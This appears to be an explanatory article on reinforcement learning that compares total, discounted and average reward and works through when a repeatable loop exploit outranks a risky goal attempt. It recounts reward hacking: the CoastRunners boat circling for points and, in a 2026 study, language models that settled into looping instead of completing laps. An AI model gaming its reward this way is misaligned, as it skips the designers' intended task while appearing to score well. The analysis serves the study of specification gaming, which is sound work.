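# Reward rate versus cumulative return: when a steady exploit beats a risky goal

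## A repeatable small reward against a risky goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many tries shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. Agents often face a choice between a small reward that they can collect repeatedly and a larger one that takes many steps to reach and may never arrive. Which is better depends on whether one combines rewards over time as a plain total, a sum in which later rewards count for less, or an average per step. The agent's choice matters in practice when the small reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, because an agent that keeps collecting it may never do the real task.

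The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes it. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team had assumed that this score would be a good enough measure of finishing the race.

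Instead of finishing the course, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets by timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

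Nearly nine years later, Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalled the boat circling "in perpetuity, never finishing the race" and argued that a language model trained on a confusing reward for being helpful is no different. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one example. A narrower reading is easier to defend, that training pushed the agent toward points and the lagoon gave more points than the race.

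### The vocabulary

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (2018), defines the basic terms used throughout the subject. At each time step, the agent is in some *state* (for the boat, roughly its position, its speed, and which targets are standing) and picks an *action*, such as turning left. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, so "circle the lagoon" and "sail the course" are two policies.

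A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities of what follows each action. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, whatever happened earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described. The boat's state would fail this requirement if it left out how long ago each target fell, because when a target returns would then depend on history that the state does not contain.

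The method rests on the *reward hypothesis*, stated in the same chapter, that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical signal. The chapter also warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game, so the designer should reward only the win. CoastRunners similarly rewarded hitting targets along the course rather than finishing the race.

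An *exploit* is behaviour that collects reward without achieving what the designer meant the reward to encourage. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for much the same thing. *Exploitation* has a different meaning in writing about learning, where it is the opposite of exploration. An agent exploits when it takes the option that looks best on present knowledge, and explores when it tries something else to find out more. An agent can therefore find an exploit by exploring, as when a boat making random turns ends up in the lagoon. Exploitation also need not involve an exploit, since it includes a boat using what it has learned to keep winning races.

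Some exploits are one-off shortcuts. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The lagoon exploit is instead a *loop*, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting state with positive net reward, so the agent can repeat it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the CoastRunners loop to a board small enough to check by hand. The agent moves around a square track and gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also step off an arrow tile and back on again, which earns the same reward as driving round and makes no progress. The agent loses 1 point per step, so stepping off and back on brings a net gain of 1. *Traversing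 the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed well-behaved agents for the same board, and trained them on a hidden measure of progress around the track, because an agent that trains on the points alone discovers the exploit by itself.

### The running example

Neither boat faces much risk. CoastRunners rewarded the agent for hitting targets whether it raced or circled, and on the small board, laps and shuffling earn the same reward. The problem is harder when the designer puts a large reward on the goal itself, but reaching the goal is slow and uncertain. A made-up example with round numbers is enough to study this case.

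The agent has two choices at the start state. It can take the loop, which gives 1 point and returns it to the start one step later. Or it can begin a *goal attempt*, which takes several steps and has some probability of giving a large reward at the end. Here an attempt takes 20 steps. The first 19 give no reward, and the last gives 200 points with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, so the expected reward is 100 points. The agent cannot loop during an attempt, so it forgoes the points it would have earned from the loop in that time.

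The MDP has a start state, where the agent makes its only decision, and 19 intermediate states, where it can only continue. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal. The 1-point reward is there for some other reason, perhaps as a hint along the way, like the targets in CoastRunners.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar choice with no chance of failure. One action gives 1 point immediately, and the other gives 2 points after five steps.

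It remains to say what happens after an attempt, and there are two versions.

- In the *ending task*, no reward follows the attempt, whether it succeeded or failed. Sutton and Barto's device for this is an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and pays 0 forever.
- In the *restarting task*, the agent returns to the start after the twentieth step and chooses again between the loop and another attempt.

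In both versions the agent can loop for as long as it stays at the start, and it can still attempt the goal later.

A task is a restarting one only if the rewards after the restart count towards the same sum that the agent maximises. An ordinary training set-up is easy to mistake for a restarting task, because many tasks come in *episodes*, such as single plays of a game, and the environment goes back to a starting state after each one. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards within a single episode, so if the episode ends with the attempt, the task is an ending one, however many times the simulator resets.

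### Three ways to add up the rewards

An agent that always loops receives a reward of 1 on every step. An agent that always goes for the goal receives nineteen zeros, then 200 or 0, and after that either zeros forever or another such round. Ranking the two policies requires reducing each reward stream to a single number. Sutton and Barto ask "what precise aspect of this sequence do we wish to maximize?", and the field has three standard answers. In the formulas, $R_t$ is the reward on step $t$, counting from 1, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value when the agent follows policy $\pi$.

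The *total return* is the undiscounted sum of rewards over $N$ steps:

$$V_N(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_t\right]$$

$N$ can be a known deadline, or one can let it grow without limit and count all future steps.

The *discounted return* multiplies a reward's weight by a number $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, for each step of delay:

$$V_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

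The first reward has a weight of $1$, the second $\gamma$, and the third $\gamma^2$. In the running example, the prize on the twentieth step therefore has a weight of $\gamma^{19}$.

The *reward rate*, which the literature also calls the average reward or the gain, is the long-run reward per step:

$$\rho(\pi) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_t\right]$$

The average and the discounted sum are used largely because the total, though it looks like the natural choice, may be infinite over unlimited time, and two policies with infinite totals cannot be ranked. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes this history. Ronald Howard turned to the average in 1960 for that reason, and David Blackwell took up the discounted sum in 1962 with the same problem in mind. Discounting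 became the usual choice in reinforcement learning, but *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) reports renewed interest in the average, which suits tasks with no natural end.

All three formulas use expected values, so a 50% chance of 200 points counts the same as a certain 100 on the same step, even though each attempt yields either 200 or nothing. A risk-averse agent would need a different formula.

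*Exploit dominance* means that a given criterion ranks the loop above the goal attempt. Under discounting, for example, $V_\gamma(\text{loop}) > V_\gamma(\text{attempt})$ at a stated $\gamma$. Like the optimality of a policy, exploit dominance is defined only with respect to a criterion.

Exploit dominance also describes only a ranking, and what a trained agent does can differ from it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the small boat-race board into text and gave it to language models from 2025 without telling them the objective or what earned points. In one episode, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop after step 36 of 50 and continued even though its written reasoning noted the oscillation. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the points,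 models of every size converged on the loop.

The loop apparently did not score higher than completing laps. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended at about 22 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking had averaged 24 with its laps. That is close to the tie that Leike and colleagues built into the board. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, in which the models found the loop immediately, training reinforced it, and they never tried completing laps. So an agent can settle on a loop that does not rank higher on its own criterion. Presumably an agent can also fail to discover a loop that does rank higher.

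### Why a fixed reward function does not settle the matter

The usual diagnosis of CoastRunners blames the reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as an extra reward that "changed the optimal policy", and they attribute such cases to a mistake in specifying the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. This seems right but incomplete. A reward function assigns a number to each step, but it does not set how much a point now is worth relative to a point twenty steps later, and the choice between the loop and the goal depends on that weighting. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, used a small environment built for the purpose to show that the best policy can change with the criterion even when every reward stays the same.

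Someone therefore has to choose the criterion, and there is some disagreement about whether the discount factor belongs in it. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the discount factor "part of the objective". Naik and colleagues agree that, for common algorithms, a different discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved", but they see this as a reason against discounting. They argue that in a task that never ends, the objective should be the average reward, and a discount factor should at most be a setting of the algorithm.

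Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say $\gamma$ can be read as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. If $\gamma$ is a real interest rate or a real chance of survival, facts about the task determine its value and therefore the ranking of loop and goal. If it is a trick, whoever picked its value for convenience also picked between the loop and the goal, quite possibly without noticing. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as parts of the task specification, and by their reasoning the criterion should be included too.

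People do choose the discount factor $\gamma$ for convenience. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* uses $\gamma = 0.9$ instead of the usual 0.99 for its boat-race agents. The stated reason concerns whether an agent learns to get around the track at all, which is a sensible engineering reason but unrelated to how much anyone values a point ten steps away.

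## Total return over a fixed or unlimited horizon

Total return weights points equally on every step. In the ending task, where no reward follows the attempt, an agent with $H$ steps left collects $H$ points by looping throughout. If it begins the attempt at once, it expects 100 points when $H$ is at least 20 and none otherwise, because the prize arrives on the twentieth step.

If the agent must commit to one of these behaviours, the attempt wins for $H$ from 20 to 99, the two tie at 100, and the loop wins beyond that. The loop also wins below 20, when there is no time to finish an attempt. More generally, if the loop pays $r$ per step and the attempt takes $L$ steps and pays $R$ with probability $p$, the attempt wins when

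$$L \le H < \frac{pR}{r}$$

A designer who knows the deadline can therefore raise the upper limit by raising the prize. With a prize of 2,000 points instead of 200, the attempt beats the exploit on total return for deadlines of up to 999 steps.

### An agent that can use the clock

The agent in the example can also do both. If it knows how many steps remain, it can loop until the last 20 steps and then attempt the goal. Its expected total is then $(H-20)+100 = H+80$ points.

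| Steps left | Loop throughout | Attempt at once | Loop, then attempt in the last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | no time |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 130 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 580 |

Working backwards from the deadline gives the same plan. With 20 steps left, attempting is worth 100 and looping is worth 20. With 21 left, looping once and then attempting is worth 101, which beats attempting now. Waiting is also better whenever more steps remain, so the agent starts the attempt only when exactly 20 are left.

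The 80 extra points are the 100 expected from the prize minus the 20 that the agent gives up by not looping during the attempt. This margin is the same for every $H$ of 20 or more, so pure looping is never the best plan under such a deadline. The designer may still be unhappy with this behavior, because an agent with 500 steps left spends 480 of them on the exploit before it tries the goal, and then it fails half the time.

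Economists and control engineers know plans of this shape well. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) surveys problems in which the best plan for a long but finite period moves to the best steady state, stays near it most of the time, and may leave towards the end. The time spent away from the steady state stays below a fixed limit however long the period is. In the running example, that time is 20 steps. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) calls the final stretch the "leaving arc" and gives the example of someone who does best to spend all the available money by the end. The goal attempt is also a leaving arc. It gives up the loop's remaining reward, which is small near the end of the period.

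An agent can follow a plan that depends on the time left only if its state includes that time. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) tests this with a minimal problem. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or earn 1 point by jumping into a trap, where it loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know the time left cannot learn this plan, and does best by never jumping.

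Pardo and colleagues also trained simulated robots. A hopping robot that could observe the time remaining learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, gaining a little distance before it fell. Without that information, and with no discounting, an agent settled for staying in place and collecting the bonus for staying alive. The agent learned this loop while training on total return, but that is weak evidence that the loop had a higher total return, because undiscounted training without the time remaining often failed badly.

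### Replanning over a moving window

Many planning agents have no deadline. They find the best plan for a fixed number of steps, $h$, take its first step, and then plan $h$ steps ahead again. *Models of Optimal Behavior* calls this receding-horizon control. At the start state, the agent faces the calculation above with $h$ in place of $H$, except that $h$ stays the same after each step.

- With $h$ below 20, the prize lies outside the window and the agent loops.
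- With $h=20$, it attempts the goal at once, for 100 points against 20.
- With $h=21$, its best plan is to loop once and then attempt. It loops once, the window moves along by a step, and the best plan is again to loop once and then attempt. It never attempts the goal. Any longer window has the same result.

So only one window length leads to a goal attempt, and looking further ahead does not help. The agent with $h=21$ includes the goal in every plan it makes, but it always plans to start one step later, so it never makes the attempt.

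*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) makes this point with an even simpler task. In each cycle, an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or act, and only its first act earns a reward. Acting first in cycle $k$ earns $(k-1)/k$, so the reward is 0 in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2 and 2/3 in cycle 3. With a window of two cycles, waiting once and then acting always beats acting now. But in the next cycle the agent "throws its original plan overboard" and waits again, so it never earns any reward, while the looping agent earns a point per step.

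Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, distinguish this moving horizon from a fixed lifetime, where the end does not move and the agent keeps to its plans. They also say that serious problems from a moving horizon seem rare in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. However, a task does reward such waiting if it contains a loop that gives repeated reward.

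The problem arises in model predictive control, where a controller runs a machine or a chemical plant by replanning at every step. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) discusses a system that can wait at a cost of 1 per step, or enter a cycle at a cost of 1. The steps of the cycle cost 0 and 1.5 in turn, so its average cost of 0.75 is lower than the cost of waiting. But if the planning window has an odd number of steps, waiting first makes the plan end on a zero-cost step. With a window of three, that lowers the planned cost from 2.5 to 2. The controller carries out only the wait before replanning, so it waits for ever, even with a very long window.

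One fix is to carry out more of each plan before making a new one. In the running example, an agent with $h$ of 20 or more must carry out $h-19$ steps to finish the planned loops and begin the attempt, from which it cannot turn back. Schwenkel and colleagues object that in their setting this requires knowing the length of the best cycle in advance. They instead weight the steps of the window linearly, from 1 for the first to $1/h$ for the last, so later steps count less.

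With this weighting, the agent in the running example attempts the goal at once for every $h$ from 22 to 99. Looping once more earns 1 point at full weight but lowers the weight of the prize by $1/h$, which reduces its value by $100/h$ points, so delaying increases the weighted return only when $h$ is above 100. At 20 and 21, the agent loops because the prize falls so close to the end of the window that it hardly counts. Above 100, the agent again postpones the goal forever. This is arguably the right behaviour, since Schwenkel and colleagues designed the weighting to achieve the best long-run average, and looping achieves that in the ending task.

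A window that is too short causes a different failure, because the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead to include the prize. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar choice to prove that agents planning $k$ steps ahead do not always come to behave like agents with an unlimited horizon. One action gives a small, steady reward, and the other gives nothing for $k$ steps and then a larger reward forever. The proof also requires the agent to be pessimistic about its own later behaviour, which keeps it choosing the small reward.

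Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent keep postponing a large reward, even without a moving window. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated an agent that could take 4 points a step or work for six steps to earn 1,000. Its hyperbolic weights made a step of delay matter much more for near rewards than for distant ones. At one of the 11 settings they tried, the agent planned on every step to stay for one more step and then leave for the 1,000, so it never left. It scored 792 over 200 steps, against 33,000 for an agent that kept going for the large reward.

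### No deadline at all

The agent with the clock starts its attempt when 20 steps remain, so the attempt comes later as $H$ grows, and with no deadline it never comes. Never attempting the goal also gives the larger total return, because looping forever earns $1+1+1+\dots$, which grows without bound, while looping $k$ times and then attempting the goal earns $k+100$, which is finite for every $k$.

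Raising the prize helps under a deadline but not with unlimited time. Even if the prize were a billion points and certain, the plan would be worth $k$ plus a billion, which is still finite. The ranking also changes abruptly at infinity. For every finite $H$ of at least 20, the plan that ends with an attempt beats pure looping by 80 points, but with unlimited time pure looping beats every plan that ever stops.

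Hutter's examples show that extending the best finite-horizon plan to an unlimited horizon can also leave an agent with no reward. If the agent that acts only once lives for $m$ cycles, it should wait until cycle $m$ to act, for a reward of $(m-1)/m$. If it lives forever, the same reasoning makes it wait forever and collect 0, though it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked by acting late enough.

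Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a version under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". For every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, an agent can take $l$ days of holiday. Holidays pay 1 point a day and work pays nothing. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100, which earns 100 points. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would earn only about 73. As the lifetime grows, so does the best initial stretch of work, and the immortal agent works for ever for a total of 0. (It is an odd sort of laziness.)

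The immortal worker does as badly as possible by its own criterion, while the immortal looper's total really is infinite. Total return over unlimited time ranks the loop first in the ending task, so a better planner would still choose the loop.

The difficulty also appears in the equations that many learning algorithms solve. Let $v$ be the best total obtainable from the start state. One round of the loop earns 1 point and leaves the agent where it was, so

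$$v = \max(1+v,\ 100)$$

No finite $v$ satisfies this. If the loop paid 0, the equation would be $v=\max(v,100)$, which holds for every $v \ge 100$. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke et al., 2025) shows that in such a case, an algorithm that starts with too high an estimate may never lower it.

Even the correct value of 100 would not be enough to make the agent attempt the goal. Looping would have the same value as attempting, because the agent could still make the attempt one step later, and an agent that always broke the tie in favour of looping would collect nothing. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives a small example of this.

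### Comparing infinite totals

Suppose the start state had another loop that gave 2 points per round instead of 1. Anyone would prefer it, but over an unlimited horizon both loops have infinite total return, so total return cannot rank them. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps before it starts to loop also gets the same infinite total as one that starts immediately.

One response is to consider only tasks where the problem cannot arise. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points to planning problems in which the agent can collect the goal reward at most once and every action carries a penalty, which keeps the total from growing without limit. Lee and Ryu assume that, under every policy, the rewards and the penalties each have a finite expected total. They prove that if a policy is certain to keep returning to a state, the average reward there must be zero. Reinforcement learning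 for language models fits their assumption when the reward comes once, at the end of the output. The running example does not fit, because the start state gives a reward of 1 on each pass through the loop. These conditions exclude that loop, so they don't help rank it against a goal.

Discounting is the usual repair, but it is also possible to keep every reward at full weight and compare running totals. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, reviews the rules for doing so. Under the *overtaking* criterion, policy $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ if

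$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\bigl[V_N(\pi)-V_N(\pi')\bigr] \ge 0$$

This means $\pi$ may trail for a while, but any shortfall must eventually shrink to zero. A policy is overtaking optimal if it passes this test against every other policy. The 2-point loop passes against the 1-point loop because its lead after $N$ steps is $N$ points. The overtaking criterion can also distinguish between plans that are equal under ordinary optimality. In an example from *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019), where the agent only has to reach a target, some optimal strategies are not overtaking optimal.

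The overtaking criterion sometimes has no winner. In an example that Jonsson adapts from earlier work, one choice gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other gives $c$ first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. If $c$ is 0.5, the first stream leads by 1.5 after every odd step and trails by 0.5 after every even one, so neither overtakes the other. *Average overtaking* settles such cases by averaging the lead over time, which here favours the first stream by 0.5. Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies five conditions, including that more reward on any step is better and that swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference, then any stationary policy it ranks above all other stationary policies is also the best of them under average overtaking.

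Neither rule makes the goal the better choice in the ending task. A plan that loops $k$ times and then attempts the goal moves ahead of the pure loop when the expected prize arrives, but the pure loop catches up at step $k+100$ and gains a point on every step after that.

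## Discounting and the effective horizon

Discounting can stop the pure loop from ever catching up with a plan that attempts the goal. Each of the loop's points counts for less than the one before, so their total is finite, and a large enough prize can exceed it. But the prize is also discounted, so it counts for less the longer the agent takes to reach it.

### The break-even condition

Take the ending task, with loop reward $r$, attempt length $T$ (the $L$ of the previous section), success probability $p$ and prize $R$. Looping forever is worth

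$$r + r\gamma + r\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

The prize arrives on step $T$, so the attempt is worth $pR\gamma^{T-1}$. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that definitions of the return number the rewards differently but agree that the first has a weight of 1. The attempt therefore wins when

$$pR\,\gamma^{T-1}(1-\gamma) > r$$

Here $pR$ is the expected prize, and $\gamma^{T-1}$ is the fraction of its value that remains after the wait. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts a single reward into an equivalent steady reward, because an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ values $X$ now the same as $(1-\gamma)X$ on every step forever. So the left side is the steady reward equivalent to the attempt, and the right side is the steady reward from the loop.

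The agent could also loop $k$ times and then attempt the goal. That plan is worth $1-\gamma^k$ times the value of looping forever plus $\gamma^k$ times the value of attempting at once. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two values. A discounted agent in this task therefore never plans to attempt the goal later, unlike the agents with a deadline or a moving window.

In the running example, $r=1$, $T=20$ and $pR=100$, which gives these values:

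| γ | Loop forever | Attempt at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 37.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98.1 |

The attempt has the higher discounted return only for $\gamma$ between about 0.876 and 0.987, which corresponds to the usual effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, of about 8 to 78 steps. The common setting of 0.99 is just above this range, so an agent using it prefers the exploit, while an agent using 0.9 prefers the goal.

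Very impatient and very patient agents both choose the loop. At $\gamma=0.8$, the agent loops because the prize keeps only 1.4% of its value by the time it arrives. At $\gamma=0.99$, the prize keeps 83% of its value, but the agent would have to give up loop rewards worth 100 points to pursue it.

The change needed to make the attempt worth more than the loop also depends on the discount factor. For the impatient agent ($\gamma=0.8$), halving the attempt to 10 steps is enough, since it raises the attempt's value to 13.4 points, well above the loop's 5. For the patient agent ($\gamma=0.99$), even a one-step attempt would only tie with the loop. Doubling the prize instead makes the attempt better for the patient agent, at 165 points against 100, but not for the impatient one, at 2.9 against 5.

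*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) has an example with a similar window and no loop. One branch gives 10 points at once, while the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is better only for $\gamma$ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the 50 points are discounted too heavily, and above it the later loss cancels too much of them. In another example, one branch gives 10 points at once and the other gives 200 after four steps. The ranking changes only once, at about $\gamma = 0.47$, because no loss follows the larger reward.

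A policy that is best at two values of $\gamma$ is therefore not necessarily best at every value in between. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this point to work by Richard Smallwood in 1966. For a finite MDP, the range of $\gamma$ divides into finitely many intervals, with one policy best throughout each, and the same policy can be best in several separate intervals, as the loop is in the running example.

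### Prizes too small for any discount factor

The left side of the break-even condition is zero at $\gamma=0$ and at $\gamma=1$, with a single peak between them. Setting the derivative of $\gamma^{T-1}(1-\gamma)$ to zero gives

$$(T-1)\gamma^{T-2} - T\gamma^{T-1} = 0, \qquad \gamma = \frac{T-1}{T}$$

The discount factor most favourable to the goal is the one whose effective horizon equals the length of the attempt. For a 20-step attempt, this is $\gamma=0.95$.

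At the peak, the attempt in the running example is worth an income of 1.89 points per step, against 1 from the loop. If the expected prize were 50 points instead of 100, the peak would be only 0.94, and the loop would win at every $\gamma$. The smallest expected prize that can win at any $\gamma$ is about 53 points. In general it is

$$pR = r\,T\left(\frac{T}{T-1}\right)^{T-1}$$

For long attempts this approaches $e \approx 2.72$ times the $rT$ points the loop would yield during the attempt. Discounting is stricter here than total return with a deadline. An expected prize of 50 points beats pure looping on total return for every deadline from 20 to 49 steps, but it does not rank first under any discount factor.

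A larger prize widens the range of effective horizons over which the attempt wins, mostly by raising the upper limit. With an expected prize of 1,000 points, the range is about 4 to 981 steps, compared with 8 to 78 before. The upper limit grows roughly in proportion to the prize, while the lower limit falls slowly because the prize loses value exponentially during the wait.

### What the effective horizon measures

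Geometric discounting gives some weight to rewards at every distance, including those beyond the effective horizon. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon, is the sum of all the weights divided by the first one. For $\gamma$ near 1, about 63% of the total weight falls within that many steps, and the rest falls on later steps.

Hutter's own effective horizon is shorter. It is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$, the number of steps that contain half the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalises this to the number of steps that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight, which is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up.

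| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps with half the weight | Steps with 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |

These measures depend only on the discount weights, so they are not enough to predict whether an agent will pursue a distant reward. Hutter remarks that an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, which is a reasonable rule of thumb when rewards are similar in size. But if the prize in the running example were 100 steps away, this agent would still attempt it if the expected prize were more than about 3,200 points.

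Dewanto and Gallagher describe a measure that does account for the size of rewards. If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, counting the first $\log_\gamma\bigl((1-\gamma)\epsilon/r_{\max}\bigr)$ steps gives a total within $\epsilon$ points of the full discounted sum. With $\gamma=0.95$, a largest reward of 200 and an error of 1 point, that is 162 steps. The bound is conservative because it allows for a reward of 200 on every later step.

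With discounting, the choice between two options can stop changing once the plan is long enough. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), on planning energy systems, gives an example with two options whose costs both rise over time, one steadily and the other alternating above and below it. Without discounting, the cheaper option keeps changing as the plan is extended. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the choice stops changing once the plan covers about 17 years.

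In the running example, an immediate attempt at the goal overtakes pure looping in cumulative discounted return on step 20, at both $\gamma=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.99$. At 0.95 the attempt stays ahead, but at 0.99 the loop overtakes it on step 175. At 0.99, a calculation that stopped at the nominal horizon of 100 steps would therefore rank the attempt first, even though the agent prefers the loop.

In experiments by Samiei and colleagues, the most useful horizon depended heavily on the task. They trained agents on small grids with ten different discount factors. For collecting 40 items, the best horizon was about 16 steps when the items lay in tight clusters and about 32 when they were more spread out. For reaching a single 40-point goal past lava, anything from 32 to 512 steps worked well. A third task combined a large reward that expired with small ones that did not, and 128 steps worked best.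 These results also reflect how easily agents learn at each discount factor, so they do not test the criterion alone.

### Horizons that grow with age

With geometric weights, the agent looks equally far ahead at every age. Hutter also considers weights that fall more slowly, such as $1/(k(k+1))$ at step $k$. Half of the weight remaining at step $k$ then lies within the next $k$ steps, so the horizon grows with the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing because it avoids fixing one timescale in advance, and suggests that people aged $k$ usually don't plan much more than $k$ years ahead. A weight of about $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ makes the horizon grow even faster, roughly as $k^2$.

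Under the $1/(k(k+1))$ weights, an agent that starts the running example at step 1 does best to loop 12 times and begin the attempt on step 13, because its horizon is too short at first but grows long enough. If the agent reaches the start state on step 54 or later, looping forever is better, because its horizon has grown past the upper limit at which the attempt is worthwhile.

The young agent here postpones the goal but keeps to its plan, because each discount weight is tied to a fixed time step, whatever the agent's age when it plans. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls such discounting time consistent. The hyperbolic agent in the previous section instead tied its weights to the delay from the present, and at every step it planned to leave one step later.

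### The length of a step

A discount factor sets the effective horizon in steps, so the horizon's duration depends on how long a step lasts. At $\gamma=0.99$ the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is half a second if a step lasts 5 milliseconds and more than three months if it lasts a day.

*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) ran a control task with steps of 50, 10 and 2 milliseconds, using discount factors of 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996. The effective horizons are 100, 500 and 2,500 steps, all equal to 5 seconds. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) uses the general rule of raising the discount factor $\gamma$ to the power of the step length, $\delta t$, to prevent "unfair shortsightedness".

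Omitting this correction can reverse the choice between loop and goal. Suppose someone divides each step of the running example into ten. The attempt now takes 200 steps and the loop pays 0.1 points per step, so the task is the same in real time. An agent that keeps $\gamma=0.95$ switches from the goal to the loop, because its horizon is now only two old steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ left unchanged, an agent switches from the loop to the goal, because its horizon shrinks from 100 old steps to 10, which is inside the window. With the corrected value of $0.95^{0.1}\approx0.995$, the first agent prefers the goal again.

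The correction preserves the ranking, but learning can still become harder. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* reports worse performance with finer steps and attributes it to noisier estimates over longer horizons. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a simulated engine in which fuel burns in waves travelling around a ring. The wave pattern can take roughly 25 times as long to change as one wave takes to go round. They described the engine from a viewpoint that moves with the waves, which let the controller act less often and still influence each wave.

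### The printer and the mailroom

Sridhar Mahadevan devised a small robot task to show how discounting affects repeated work. The robot's only decision is whether to go to the printer or the mailroom. The printer trip takes 5 steps and earns 5 points at the end, while the mail trip takes 10 steps and earns 20. Each trip returns the robot to its starting point, so in the long run the mail trip earns 2 points per step and the printer trip earns 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) argues that an undiscounted average suits such cyclical tasks better than discounting does.

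The two trips are worth the same when

$$\frac{5\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5} = \frac{20\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

This simplifies to $\gamma^5=1/3$, or $\gamma\approx0.803$. Below that value, the robot gets a higher discounted return by repeatedly visiting the printer. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gives this figure as a correction to Mahadevan's 0.75. The mail trip is better at every higher value of $\gamma$ because it also repeats and yields more reward per step.

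Schneckenreither then trained agents on the task with Q-learning, a standard method that learns a discounted value for each action.

| Method | Steps until the values settled | Trip preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.5 | 0.4 million | printer |
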